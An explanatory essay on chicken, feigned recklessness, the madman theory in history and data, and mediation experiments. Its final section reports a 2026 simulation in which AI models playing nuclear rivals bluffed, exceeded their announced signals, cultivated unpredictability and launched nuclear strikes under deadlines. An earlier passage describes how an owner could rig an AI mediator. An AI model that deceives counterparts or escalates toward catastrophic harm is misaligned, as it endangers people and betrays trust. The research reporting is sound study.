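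Suppose a chain meets ten local shops, one after another, and each shop knows how the chain treated the ones before it. Each shop would lose 10 in a price war. There is a 5% chance that the chain is reckless and always fights. An ordinary chain would lose 2 in a price war, so it is only slightly cautious. If there were only one shop, it would hold firm, because 5% is below its critical risk of 18%. An ordinary chain would then yield.

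With ten shops, an ordinary chain that yields once reveals to every later shop that it is ordinary. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 compared with yielding, but each later shop that gives way raises its payoff by 2. It is therefore willing to fight in each of the first eight towns. In the ninth, the ordinary chain would fight about 24% of the time, so the shop there faces a 27.5% chance of a fight and gives way. Only the last shop holds firm. Over the ten towns, the ordinary chain never fights and gets +8, whereas it would get −10 without its reputation.

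This is the best case for feigned resolve, but it depends on the fight being survivable and doing fairly little damage. If a price war cost the ordinary chain 10, each fight would cost it 9 more than yielding, and it would need at least five later victories to make up for one fight. After a nuclear war, there would be no later rivals to impress. The model therefore fits tariff disputes and border skirmishes better than the crises that made chicken famous.

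Rivals also remember when a player has yielded. An article in War on the Rocks describes how the American withdrawals from Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, and American reluctance to risk casualties in Kosovo in 1999, led Saddam Hussein to believe that the United States would not accept the losses of urban warfare to remove him. He was wrong, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. In the chain-store model, a shop that has seen the chain yield can safely hold firm because the chain's type never changes. A government, however, may be cautious over one issue and reckless over the next.

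### Hiring somebody bolder

A cautious player can also hand the decision to someone who is not cautious. Suppose A has L = 10 and appoints an agent whose L is 0.5. The agent holds firm whatever B does. If B sees the appointment and knows that A cannot reverse it, B yields and A gets +1.

If B doesn't know about the agent, or takes the agent for an ordinary diplomat, B expects A to yield and holds firm. The agent holds firm too, and A gets −10 when it could have had −1. As with any other commitment, A gains only if the chance that B fails to yield is below about 18%, so B has to be at least 82% likely to find out that the agent is a hard-liner.

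A government could also delegate to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ask how dangerous it would be to weaponise automated nuclear systems. Nobody can bribe or frighten such a machine, which is an advantage in a commitment. But it may fire by mistake or meet a rival that cannot yield, and both dangers count towards the 18% limit. If nuclear war is a thousand times as bad as yielding, A can accept only a 0.2% chance of war, and a government would struggle to show that an untested system was that safe.

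### From Ellsberg's lecture to Nixon's theory

The strategist Daniel Ellsberg first fully stated the idea that madness can be useful in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture at the Boston Public Library in March 1959. According to McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a war that would be terrible for both sides is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg thought the blackmailer could be convincing by being unpredictable, so that the victim sees at least a 1% chance of his taking any given action. Or he could be perfectly consistent but have unusual payoffs, for instance because he doesn't mind war or will accept nothing short of total victory.

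In chicken, the second blackmailer is reckless, with an L below 1. The first may have any L, because he doesn't act on it. A 1% chance of war makes the victim give way only if the victim's L is at least 199, which is plausible for nuclear war but for little else.

Ellsberg did not mean this as advice to his own government. In a letter to the Harvard Crimson about the same lectures, he described them as an abstract analysis of threats and bargaining power. He later told McManus that the theory was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. In the 1960s Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, gave the best-known illustration of the idea, in which a driver gets into the car visibly drunk and wearing very dark glasses, then throws the steering wheel out of the window once he is up to speed.

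The theory is associated with Richard Nixon because of a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff. In Haldeman's account, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, could not be restrained when angry, and had his hand on the nuclear button. The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman* points out that Nixon repudiated the theory. Ellsberg did not think he had influenced Nixon.

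A record of a 1972 conversation, published by the historians Burr and Kimball (2015), is better evidence for the strategy than Haldeman's recollection. In it, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained that the other side should think "we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. Burr and Kimball trace the idea to Nixon's years as vice president under Dwight Eisenhower. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped to end the Korean War. When officials searched the files in 1965, they found no warning that specific, only signals that could have been read as one. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong, so Nixon may have learned the strategy from a case in which it hadn't worked.

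### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 and wanted North Vietnam to make concessions at the peace talks in Paris. Within weeks, military planners had drawn up a list of "indicator actions", some real and some feigned, to make the leaders in Hanoi fear an escalation. One was a visit to the Far East by experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, passed on the list but wrote that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its prospects.

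In the spring, the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of its ports. This had no effect. Nixon and Kissinger then warned Hanoi that it would face "measures of great consequence and force" unless it responded by 1 November. They prepared a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine and bomb North Vietnam. In late September, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Nixon telephoned, as planned, to say that the train had left the station.

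Nixon cancelled the attack in October. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, count the huge protests planned for October and November among his reasons for putting off escalation. He instead ordered a worldwide nuclear alert, which ran from 13 to 30 October. Burr and Kimball describe bombers on higher alert, missile submarines sent to sea and destroyers manoeuvring in the Gulf of Aden. The Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear-armed aircraft to fly patrols over eastern Alaska. The planners wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without being alarmed, and the public not to notice it. They ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the risk of an incident.

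Few of the people involved in the alert knew its purpose, and the commanders who carried it out could only guess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote afterwards that it was hard to measure success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not determine the purpose either, but they gave two possible explanations. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to press Hanoi for a deal, as Burr and Kimball think, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, which was in a border dispute with the Soviet Union.

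If the alert was about Vietnam, it failed. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute concern among the Soviets. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may not have noticed. Crews on Soviet ships did notice the American movements in the Gulf of Aden, but that doesn't mean they saw them as a nuclear threat over Vietnam.

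The bluffing model suggests another reason for the failure. Nixon hid the alert from his own public, so he could end it without embarrassment, and backing down was no worse for him than it would have been without the alert. This is the first row of the table above, where B ignores every display. A public alert would have been more convincing, but it would have drawn more protesters, who were already part of the reason he was bluffing instead of bombing as he had planned.

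A bluff that fails to impress can still be dangerous. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) conclude that the October alert was both ineffective and hazardous, and call it "the worst of all worlds". A leader who wants to create a small, carefully chosen risk has to rely on people with aims of their own. Sagan and Suri report that during the alert, officers fought some presidential orders, ignored others, and carried out some more vigorously than the White House had intended because that suited their own organisations.

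### Do leaders with a reputation for madness do better?

One president's failure proves little. The largest statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox* (Roseanne McManus, 2021), uses news reports to score how mad many leaders seemed to others. After it first appeared online in 2019, McManus (2020) corrected a coding error in her measure of military power, and the results given here are the corrected ones.

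The study has two parts. The first tests general deterrence, or whether a reputation for madness keeps others from starting trouble. It covers 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, and the outcome is whether one started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening or using force. The second part covers 759 disputes that did start, and the outcome is whether the target responded with threats or force of its own. If a madman's threats work, his targets should respond less often. The figures in brackets are coefficients, and a positive one means that the outcome was more likely than for a leader with no such reputation.

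| Outcome | Slight reputation for madness | Strong reputation for madness |
|---|---|---|
| Another state starts a dispute with the leader | more likely (0.17) | much more likely (0.90) |
| The leader starts a dispute and the target fights back | no clear effect (−0.18) | more likely (0.44) |
| Another state starts a dispute and the leader fights back | no clear effect (−0.21) | less likely (−0.56) |

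Leaders whom others thought slightly mad were about 1.4 times as likely to be targeted as leaders with no such reputation. Oddly, the last row shows that leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with force when challenged. Some of these leaders may have been more cautious than they looked, though they may also have faced much stronger challengers.

McManus found that a slight reputation for madness helped one group, leaders who started a dispute while holding less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. Their targets were less likely to fight back. She concludes that the main apparent beneficiaries are militarily weak leaders whom others see as only slightly mad, who are quite different from a superpower president threatening nuclear war.

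The deterrence result is more reliable than the crisis result. It held up when McManus used only sources from outside the United States, when she left out the English-speaking Western countries, and when she averaged the reputation over five or ten years. The harmful effect in crises disappeared with that averaging. The crisis result for strong reputations also rests on very few cases, since leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes.

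The effect of a reputation for madness is also hard to separate from other causes. Twelve of the twenty observations with the most influence on the deterrence result involve Saddam Hussein, whose enemies had many reasons to confront him. Newspapers may call a leader mad because a conflict is already coming. McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the year before, but hostility between states often lasts longer than a year.

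Her survey of earlier research shows the same split. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership could not persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Psychologists, however, found that negotiators who show anger or volatile emotions can win concessions. That is easier to explain if the negotiator showing anger would lose little from a failed deal, and so may really be willing to walk out.

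### A madman cannot promise peace

B has a reason to yield only if yielding ends the danger. A leader who seems willing to start a war over anything may start one after B has given way, or come back with another demand. McManus thinks a reputation for madness so often backfires because, although it makes the threat of war more believable, it makes the promise of peace less believable.

In the bluffing example, B yields if the chance that A is reckless is above 18%. This assumes that a reckless A stops once B yields. If a reckless A would still attack half the time, yielding protects B less, so B yields only if the chance that A is reckless is above 31%. Only about 12% of cautious players can then bluff, half as many as before. If a reckless A would always attack, B would give up the prize it could have taken from a bluffer and get no protection in return, so no display by A could make yielding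 worthwhile.

McManus's evidence for the mistrust explanation is mixed. If mistrust is the problem, a leader with a reputation for madness should do worst when his country is strong enough to attack again. A strong reputation for madness did do more harm to more powerful countries in crises, but in general deterrence it did more harm to weaker ones, which the theory did not predict.

The same reasoning suggests which kind of madness might work. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus distinguishes leaders with extreme preferences from leaders who don't weigh consequences at all, and madness about one issue from madness about everything. She argues that extreme preferences about a single issue help most, provided the two sides are bargaining over that issue. A leader with such preferences has a low L for this prize and an ordinary L for everything else, so a rival that concedes the prize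 can expect to be left alone.

McManus's example is Adolf Hitler in 1938. His opponents at first thought he was fanatical only about uniting Germans in one state, and they let him have the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The reputation won him that one concession, and he lost it six months later when he occupied Prague and showed it was false. In September 1939 Britain and France went to war with him over Poland. McManus compares him with Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and the Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi, but cautions that other factors affected all four outcomes.

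### What it costs at home

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries. Most earlier research had found less clear support for the strategy. But he also found that it does the leader significant harm at home, which may make it less effective.

His first finding seems to contradict McManus's, but the two methods address different questions. An experimenter can vary a leader's apparent sanity while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with historical cases. But survey respondents risk nothing by their answers. Governments in a real crisis may mistrust a mad leader's promises in ways that respondents to a short scenario have little reason to consider.

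In the bluffing example, a display of recklessness is believable only if backing down would hurt the leader, and for an elected leader much of that harm comes from voters. If the same voters dislike leaders who look unstable, the leader loses support just by making the display. Cautious and reckless leaders both lose this support, so the loss makes bluffing less attractive without making the bluff more convincing.

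### Trump's open use of the tactic

Donald Trump has done openly what Nixon tried to do in secret. As McManus recounts, Trump told an interviewer in 2016 that America needed unpredictability. In 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong Un's problem, not his own. In 2019 he claimed credit for bringing North Korea to the bargaining table with an approach that others had called crazy.

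An openly declared strategy of seeming mad may still work, because the rival may not be sure that the madness is only an act. A rival who knew it was an act should ignore it. In DW's *Trump's madman tactics and the psychology of bluffing* (2025), McManus says she often cannot tell whether Trump is using the madman theory or following genuine impulses. She also says that leaders who never carry out their threats tend to lose a reputation for madness, but that Trump can probably keep his by following through some of the time, as he did with tariffs.

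How often A must carry out its threats depends on what the rival stands to lose. If the rival's L is 10 and it cannot tell which threats are real, it should yield once A carries out more than 18% of them. In a trade dispute, where a fight might be only twice as bad for the rival as giving way, A would have to carry out more than two-thirds. A record of following through that would make a country yield under threat of nuclear war may therefore not be enough when the threat is a tariff.

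Andrew Latham, a political scientist, is more sceptical. Latham (2026), in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, argues that the tactic needed three conditions that have now gone:

- information travelled slowly, so that a leader's behaviour could stay ambiguous;
- the adversary was stable and afraid of miscalculation, as Soviet leaders were;
- the leader's country normally behaved with restraint, so that a wild threat stood out.

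Latham argues that unpredictability no longer coerces anyone once everyone expects it. His examples are Greenland, where threats strained NATO without winning compliance, and Iran, where strikes did not produce lasting leverage. He adds that India responded to American tariff threats by strengthening its ties with China, which is a way of escaping the game. He still sees a use for limited ambiguity, such as the United States' refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan.

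His third condition fits Seanon Wong's finding, reported by McManus, that anger from usually stoic leaders could influence the outcome of the Berlin crisis. But Latham's essay gives examples without counting successes and failures. He also says that Nixon's alert appeared to reinforce Soviet caution, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's report at the time.

Other analysts reach similar conclusions. MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* explains the theory with a game of chicken between a large car and a small one, whose driver is drunk and so disregards his own safety. It says that evidence from practice should make any leader hesitate before trying the madman act. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* accepts that the tariffs may have had a strategic logic, but predicts that the strategy will fail.

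The effect of appearing reckless also depends on the target. McManus observes that Trump has used the tactic on allies, and that early in his second term he seemed to be accommodating Russia while perhaps playing the madman towards Europe. Allies usually make long-term plans assuming the other side will keep its promises, so they have more reason than enemies to respond to apparent madness by finding other partners.

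### When both sides feign

So far only A has pretended to be reckless. If both players can appoint a bold agent and must decide simultaneously, the appointment is itself a game of chicken. A player gets +1 for being the only one to appoint an agent, but two bold agents crash. Suppose both players have L = 10 and play the ordinary mixed equilibrium if neither appoints an agent. In the mixed equilibrium of the game with appointments, each player appoints an agent about 11% of the time. The option to appoint agents raises the chance of a crash from 1% to about 2% and lowers each player's expected payoff from −0.1 to −0.2.

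Reversible displays are less safe than they seem because players use them far more often than irreversible ones. Suppose both players have made a public display, and backing down costs each of them an extra 1. This raises each player's critical risk from 10% to 20%. In the mixed equilibrium they crash 4% of the time, and each expects −1.2, of which 0.4 comes from crashes and 0.8 from the added cost of backing down.

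If a player who alone makes a display of recklessness can expect to win, because its rival can still back down with little loss, then both players are strongly tempted to make one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player makes a display about 85% of the time, the chance of a crash is about 2.9%, and each player's expected payoff is −0.86. Both would be better off if neither could make displays.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found a similar waste in a 2000 bargaining model. Each side has a small chance of being obstinate, ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones, and both sides hold out even though an immediate deal would be better for both. The same kind of imitation made the earlier brinkmanship contest between equals so dangerous.

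In McManus's data on real leaders, when both leaders in a pair had a slight reputation for madness, disputes started more often than their separate reputations would predict. This evidence is weak, because the result meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. She found no sign that such pairs behaved differently from what their separate reputations would predict once a dispute had begun.

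## Can one honest advisor trusted by both sides prevent the crash?

In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, two players with L = 10 crash 1% of the time because they choose independently. If both consult the same advisor, the advisor can make sure they never both hold firm. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea behind this, now called correlated equilibrium.

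A mediator draws an outcome at random, using odds that both players know, and privately tells each player only its own move. Either player may ignore the advice. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring it while the other obeys. In the running game, the mediator can use these odds:

| Outcome | Probability | A hears | B hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 9/11 | yield | yield |
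| Only A holds firm | 1/11 | hold firm | yield |
| Only B holds firm | 1/11 | yield | hold firm |

If A hears "hold firm", it knows that B heard "yield", so A gets +1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. If A hears "yield", there is one chance in ten that B heard "hold firm". That equals A's critical risk, so A expects −0.1 from either move and has no reason to disobey. If the mediator told both to yield any more often, A would hold firm even when told to yield.

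These are the odds of the mixed equilibrium (81%, 9%, 9% and 1%) with the crash taken out and the rest scaled up. For any L above 1, the mediator can tell both players to yield with probability up to (L − 1)/(L + 1). This limit rises as the crash gets worse, from a third at L = 2 to 98% at L = 100.

Suppose A would lose 100 in a crash and B would lose 10. The mediator can then get both to yield at most 89% of the time. At that maximum, A alone holds firm 9.9% of the time and B alone 0.9%. A wins more often because it has more to lose, so it will obey an instruction to yield even if there is only a 1% chance that B is holding firm, while B will obey only if the chance that A is firm is at least 10%. But the mediator could instead favour B every time, and A would still obey.

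### What the mediator has to keep quiet

An honest advisor tells its principal what it believes about the rival, but a mediator with two principals cannot always do this. When it tells both to yield, it knows that A would get +1 instead of 0 by holding firm, but it does not tell A. It says nothing false, and its advice is the best available to A given what A knows. A may even have agreed to the secrecy beforehand, but the mediator is still withholding a fact A would want to know.

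The arrangement fails if A can read B's instructions. A then holds firm whenever B has been told to yield, so A wins ten times in eleven and averages 0.82, while B averages −0.82. B still does best to yield when told to, even if it knows A can read its instructions. If both sides read each other's instructions and each thinks it is the only one doing so, both hold firm whenever both have been told to yield, and they crash 82% of the time.

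A public coin toss can prevent the crash without relying on secrets that might leak. If heads means that A holds firm and B yields, and tails means the reverse, each player gets 0 on average, the same as under the mediator's odds. With the mediator, usually neither player has to give way to the other, whereas the coin always names a loser. But the coin is more robust. A loser who expects the winner to hold firm would drop from −1 to −10 by disobeying, whereas a player whom the mediator tells to yield is indifferent between yielding and holding firm, so a slight doubt about the rival can lead that player to hold firm.

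### When the mediator has to ask

So far the mediator has known each player's L, but if it has to ask, the players may lie. Suppose 5% of players are reckless, and the mediator tells a player who claims to be reckless to hold firm and a rival who claims to be cautious to yield. If both claim to be cautious, the mediator uses the odds in the table. When everyone else is truthful, a cautious player expects −0.05 from telling the truth and 0.45 from claiming to be reckless, so cautious players lie. If 15% of players are reckless, a cautious player does better by telling the truth, but then cautious players yield even without a mediator.

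A player can also gain by exaggerating its fear. If A's L is 100 and B, whose L is 10, claims that its own is also 100, the mediator will tell both to yield 98% of the time. B can then hold firm whatever the mediator tells it and expect a payoff of 0.89. No mediator can prevent a crash between two reckless players, because neither would obey an instruction to yield.

### Mediators who blur what they learn

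A mediator can do more when the hidden fact is military strength. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied two countries that dispute a prize. Each country may be strong or weak, and a fight destroys part of the prize. A mediator asks each side in confidence how strong it is. The mediator then either proposes a division, which either side may reject, or gives up, and the countries fight.

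The numbers below come from a later experiment based on this model. The prize is worth 100, and a fight shrinks it to 70. Two equally strong players get 35 each in a fight, while a strong player gets all 70 against a weak one. Half of all players are strong. A strong player who knows nothing about its rival expects 52.5 from fighting, so it rejects an equal split. The most peaceful plan open to the mediator is:

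- if both report that they are weak, propose 50 each;
- if only one reports that it is strong, propose 70 for that player and 30 for the other five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each;
- if both report that they are strong, propose 50 each half the time, and otherwise give up.

A strong player who is offered 50 doesn't know whether its rival is strong. It would fight if it knew the rival was weak, but the chance that the rival is weak is only three in seven, so fighting would also bring 50 on average, and it accepts. A weak player expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or pretends to be strong, because lying might lead the mediator to give up and leave it facing a strong rival. If everyone is truthful and accepts every proposal, there is peace 87.5% of the time.

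Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who can impose settlements would do no better than the advisor. If the two sides tell each other their strength directly, nobody can make that information less precise. With these numbers, the paper's formulas then give peace at most 80% of the time, even with a public lottery to decide when talks break down.

The mediator must also be willing to give up and let a war start, or weak players have no reason to be truthful. Hörner and colleagues concede that if a mediator cannot commit to this, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

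They also point to a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that matters more for chicken. When each side's secret is its own cost of war, confidential mediation does no better than direct talks. A rival's strength affects what a player would get from a fight, so a mediator can make the player more willing to settle by keeping the player unsure of that strength. But a rival's dread of the crash affects only how the rival behaves. In the running game the secret is L, so keeping players unsure of it is unlikely to help.

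### Do people follow the advice?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, play chicken for 40 rounds against changing partners. Each player got 7 points if both yielded and nothing in a crash. If only one held firm, that player got 9 and the other got 3. These payoffs made the critical risk 40%. Each point was worth a dollar in the two rounds that counted. In 20 of the rounds, a computer privately recommended a move to each player. The experimenters announced the odds of the recommendations beforehand and told the players that they need not follow them.

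The table compares four sets of odds. The chance column shows how often the advice would have matched the players' moves if they had ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium.

| Odds of the recommendations | Obeying is best if the other obeys | Payoff if all obey | Followed | By chance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield 1/3, one holds firm 2/3 | yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 14.0% |
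| One holds firm, always (a coin toss) | yes | 6 | 67% | 50% | 11.3% |
| One holds firm 80%, both hold firm 20% | yes | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 19.2% |
| Both yield 80%, one holds firm 20% | no | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 16.9% |
| No recommendations | – | – | – | – | 15.9% |

People mostly followed advice when following it was in their interest and left both sides better off than the mixed equilibrium, which pays 5.4. In the fourth row, a player told to yield had only an 11% chance of meeting a firm rival. That was well below the critical risk, so yielding was not in the player's interest, and the advice had almost no effect even though it was well meant.

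Even good advice prevented only some crashes. In the first two rows, two players who both followed the advice could not have crashed, but in about half the pairs at least one player disobeyed. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four sets of odds. The pattern of outcomes did not differ significantly between the first two rows either, so the lower crash rate under the coin toss may be due to chance.

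Players were more likely to follow advice if following it had worked for them before, though past success explained little of their behaviour. For the third row, Duffy and Feltovich found that so many players ignored the advice that the rest had almost nothing to gain by following it.

An earlier experiment tested whether people disobey because they distrust the other player. Cason and Sharma, in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, also gave private recommendations in a game of chicken, and Duffy and Feltovich report that people followed roughly 80% of them. The odds left a player who was told to yield exactly indifferent, as the 9/11 odds do in the running game. When Cason and Sharma replaced the other player with a robot that always obeyed, the scheme worked. It also worked when another person received the robot's earnings, so people had disobeyed mainly because they doubted that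 the other player would obey, not because of feelings about what that player earned.

### A computer as mediator

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model of strong and weak players on 144 people at Columbia University. In one part of each session, the two players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they reported their strength to a computer that followed the most peaceful plan, which was displayed to everyone throughout. In a third, one of the participants acted as mediator. Half the sessions used the numbers above, and in the other half only a third of players were strong.

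| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, half strong | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peace, half strong | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Weak players who admitted it, a third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace, a third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

People were much more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their rivals, but this did not produce more peace. When half the players were strong, false claims of strength made the computer give up more often, and strong players who had told the truth rejected over a third of the equal splits it offered them.

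The blurred plan is fragile because a strong player who is offered 50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the chance that the rival is weak, given an offer of 50, rises from 42.9% to 43.7%. Fighting then yields 50.3 on average, so a strong player rejects the offer. Once strong players expect each other to reject it, accepting can bring peace only with a weak rival, whom a strong player would rather fight. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying has this effect on players who care only about average payoffs. Even if lies are so rare that they hardly change the reports, the chance of peace falls from 87.5% to about 56%.

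In fact, strong players accepted nearly 60% of these offers, possibly because they disliked the risk of fighting. Fragility cannot explain the whole result, because peace was no more common than with direct talks even when only a third of players were strong, a case in which the computer's plan involved no blurring. Casella and colleagues add that most departures from the plan barely reduced the player's own payoff, so players had little incentive to correct them, even though they led to many more fights.

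### Who controls the mediator

The economist Roger Myerson, quoted by Duffy and Feltovich, described a mediator as "a person or machine" that helps players to communicate. A single machine advising both sides has an advantage over two copies of the same model advising them separately, because one random draw decides both moves. It can also follow a published plan and give up when the plan requires it. The human mediators at Columbia earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for giving up and 20 for a rejected proposal, so they had an incentive to keep proposing whenever they thought the players would probably agree. A firm that charges for each settlement its AI mediator reaches would have the same incentive.

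Publishing the plan is not enough if one side owns the machine, because the owner may be able to read the rival's instructions or rig the draw. Suppose A secretly sets the machine to tell B to yield every time. Under the honest odds B hears "yield" ten times in eleven and has a 39% chance of hearing it ten times in a row, so its own advice would give B little sign of the rigging. B would notice after a few crises that A kept holding firm, which A should do only once in eleven. After a single crisis, though, B could not tell a rigged machine from bad luck.

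## How do AI models behave as players and advisors in a crisis?

In simulated nuclear crises, AI models have bluffed, cultivated a reputation for unpredictability and refused to make even symbolic concessions, but many models seem to take few risks in plain games of chicken. Much of the difference probably comes from what the experimenters told the models about how much they would lose by giving way.

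The most detailed crisis experiment is in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a signal declaring its intention and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The models chose from 30 descriptions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each description had a number between −95 and 1,000 that the models could not see. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.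 The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose the top step on the same turn, which never happened.

### Deadlines reversed the results

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. Half of these games ended in a knockout well before then. The table shows wins and losses, excluding games that models played against themselves.

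| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 took only mild actions even as it lost ground, and its rivals learned that they could push it. When games had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a nuclear strike and won.

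A deadline can have this effect even when a player's fear of war has not changed, because L measures how bad war is relative to yielding. Suppose nuclear war is 100 times as bad as losing a little ground this turn. If losing ground on the last turn means losing the whole contest, and that is 20 times as bad as losing a little ground, then L falls from 100 to 5 and the critical risk rises from 1% to 20%.

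This is probably not the whole explanation, because the other models did not become much bolder. On the hidden scale, Claude's average action rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the threat of certain defeat could overcome, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

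The reversal is also based on very few games. Claude won two of its three deadline games against Gemini and lost all three against GPT-5.2. The deadline games used different scenarios from the others, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios.

### Which models bluffed

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other on the hidden scale.

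| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The last column comes closest to feigned resolve, because it covers cases where the model announced more aggressive action than it took. Gemini did this most often. Claude more often did the opposite and acted more aggressively than it had announced. In Payne's reading, Claude built trust at low levels of escalation, where 84% of its actions matched its signals, and exploited that trust once nuclear weapons were involved. It exceeded its signals in 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones.

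The 50-point margin may explain part of this pattern. The lower steps are close together, so a model that announced large-scale exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as having kept its word. Near the top, a single step from 850 to 950 would count as a mismatch.

The signals also differed from the displays of recklessness discussed earlier in that they could not make a rival back down on the same turn. According to the appendix that describes the decision process, a model saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with what the rival had actually done, so a signal could only affect what the other side believed later.

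Gemini also drew on the idea behind the madman theory most often, describing unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it wrote in one game. It won the fewest games, and Payne thinks its erratic behaviour created distrust.

Some of this behavior came from Payne's instructions, which described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of high risk, and told the rival much the same about that leader. They described the other leader as cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk. Payne answers that the models' habits persisted whichever side they played. The games are also a rough test of whether a known reputation for recklessness helps. The cautious leader's side won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but it also had the larger nuclear arsenal and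 the role of aggressor, and a 10–8 split could easily be chance.

GPT-5.2 gained from the opposite reputation. In one game it had shown restraint for most of 18 turns, and Gemini expected it to stop at conventional war. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that the model "weaponized" its reputation, but allows that the pattern may have been unintentional. GPT-5.2 did signal the level of attack it chose that turn, so it had not lied about the strikes, but Gemini couldn't see the signal in time.

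### Threats and concessions

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The rival took a milder action on the next turn 27% of the time, and otherwise stayed at the same level or escalated. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, with almost the same success rate. After actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and weapons tests, the rival stepped back 25% of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike, it stepped back 18% of the time according to the main text, but in 4 of 28 cases (14%) according to an appendix.

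Payne concludes that threats more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance. The count of conditional threats shows only that they usually failed, because the 73% that failed include cases where the rival carried on as before. Payne also doesn't compare turns with threats to turns without them, so the threats may not have made escalation more likely.

The experiment became known for the figure of 95%, which has been reported for two different results. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* gives it as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's paper reports 95% for both.

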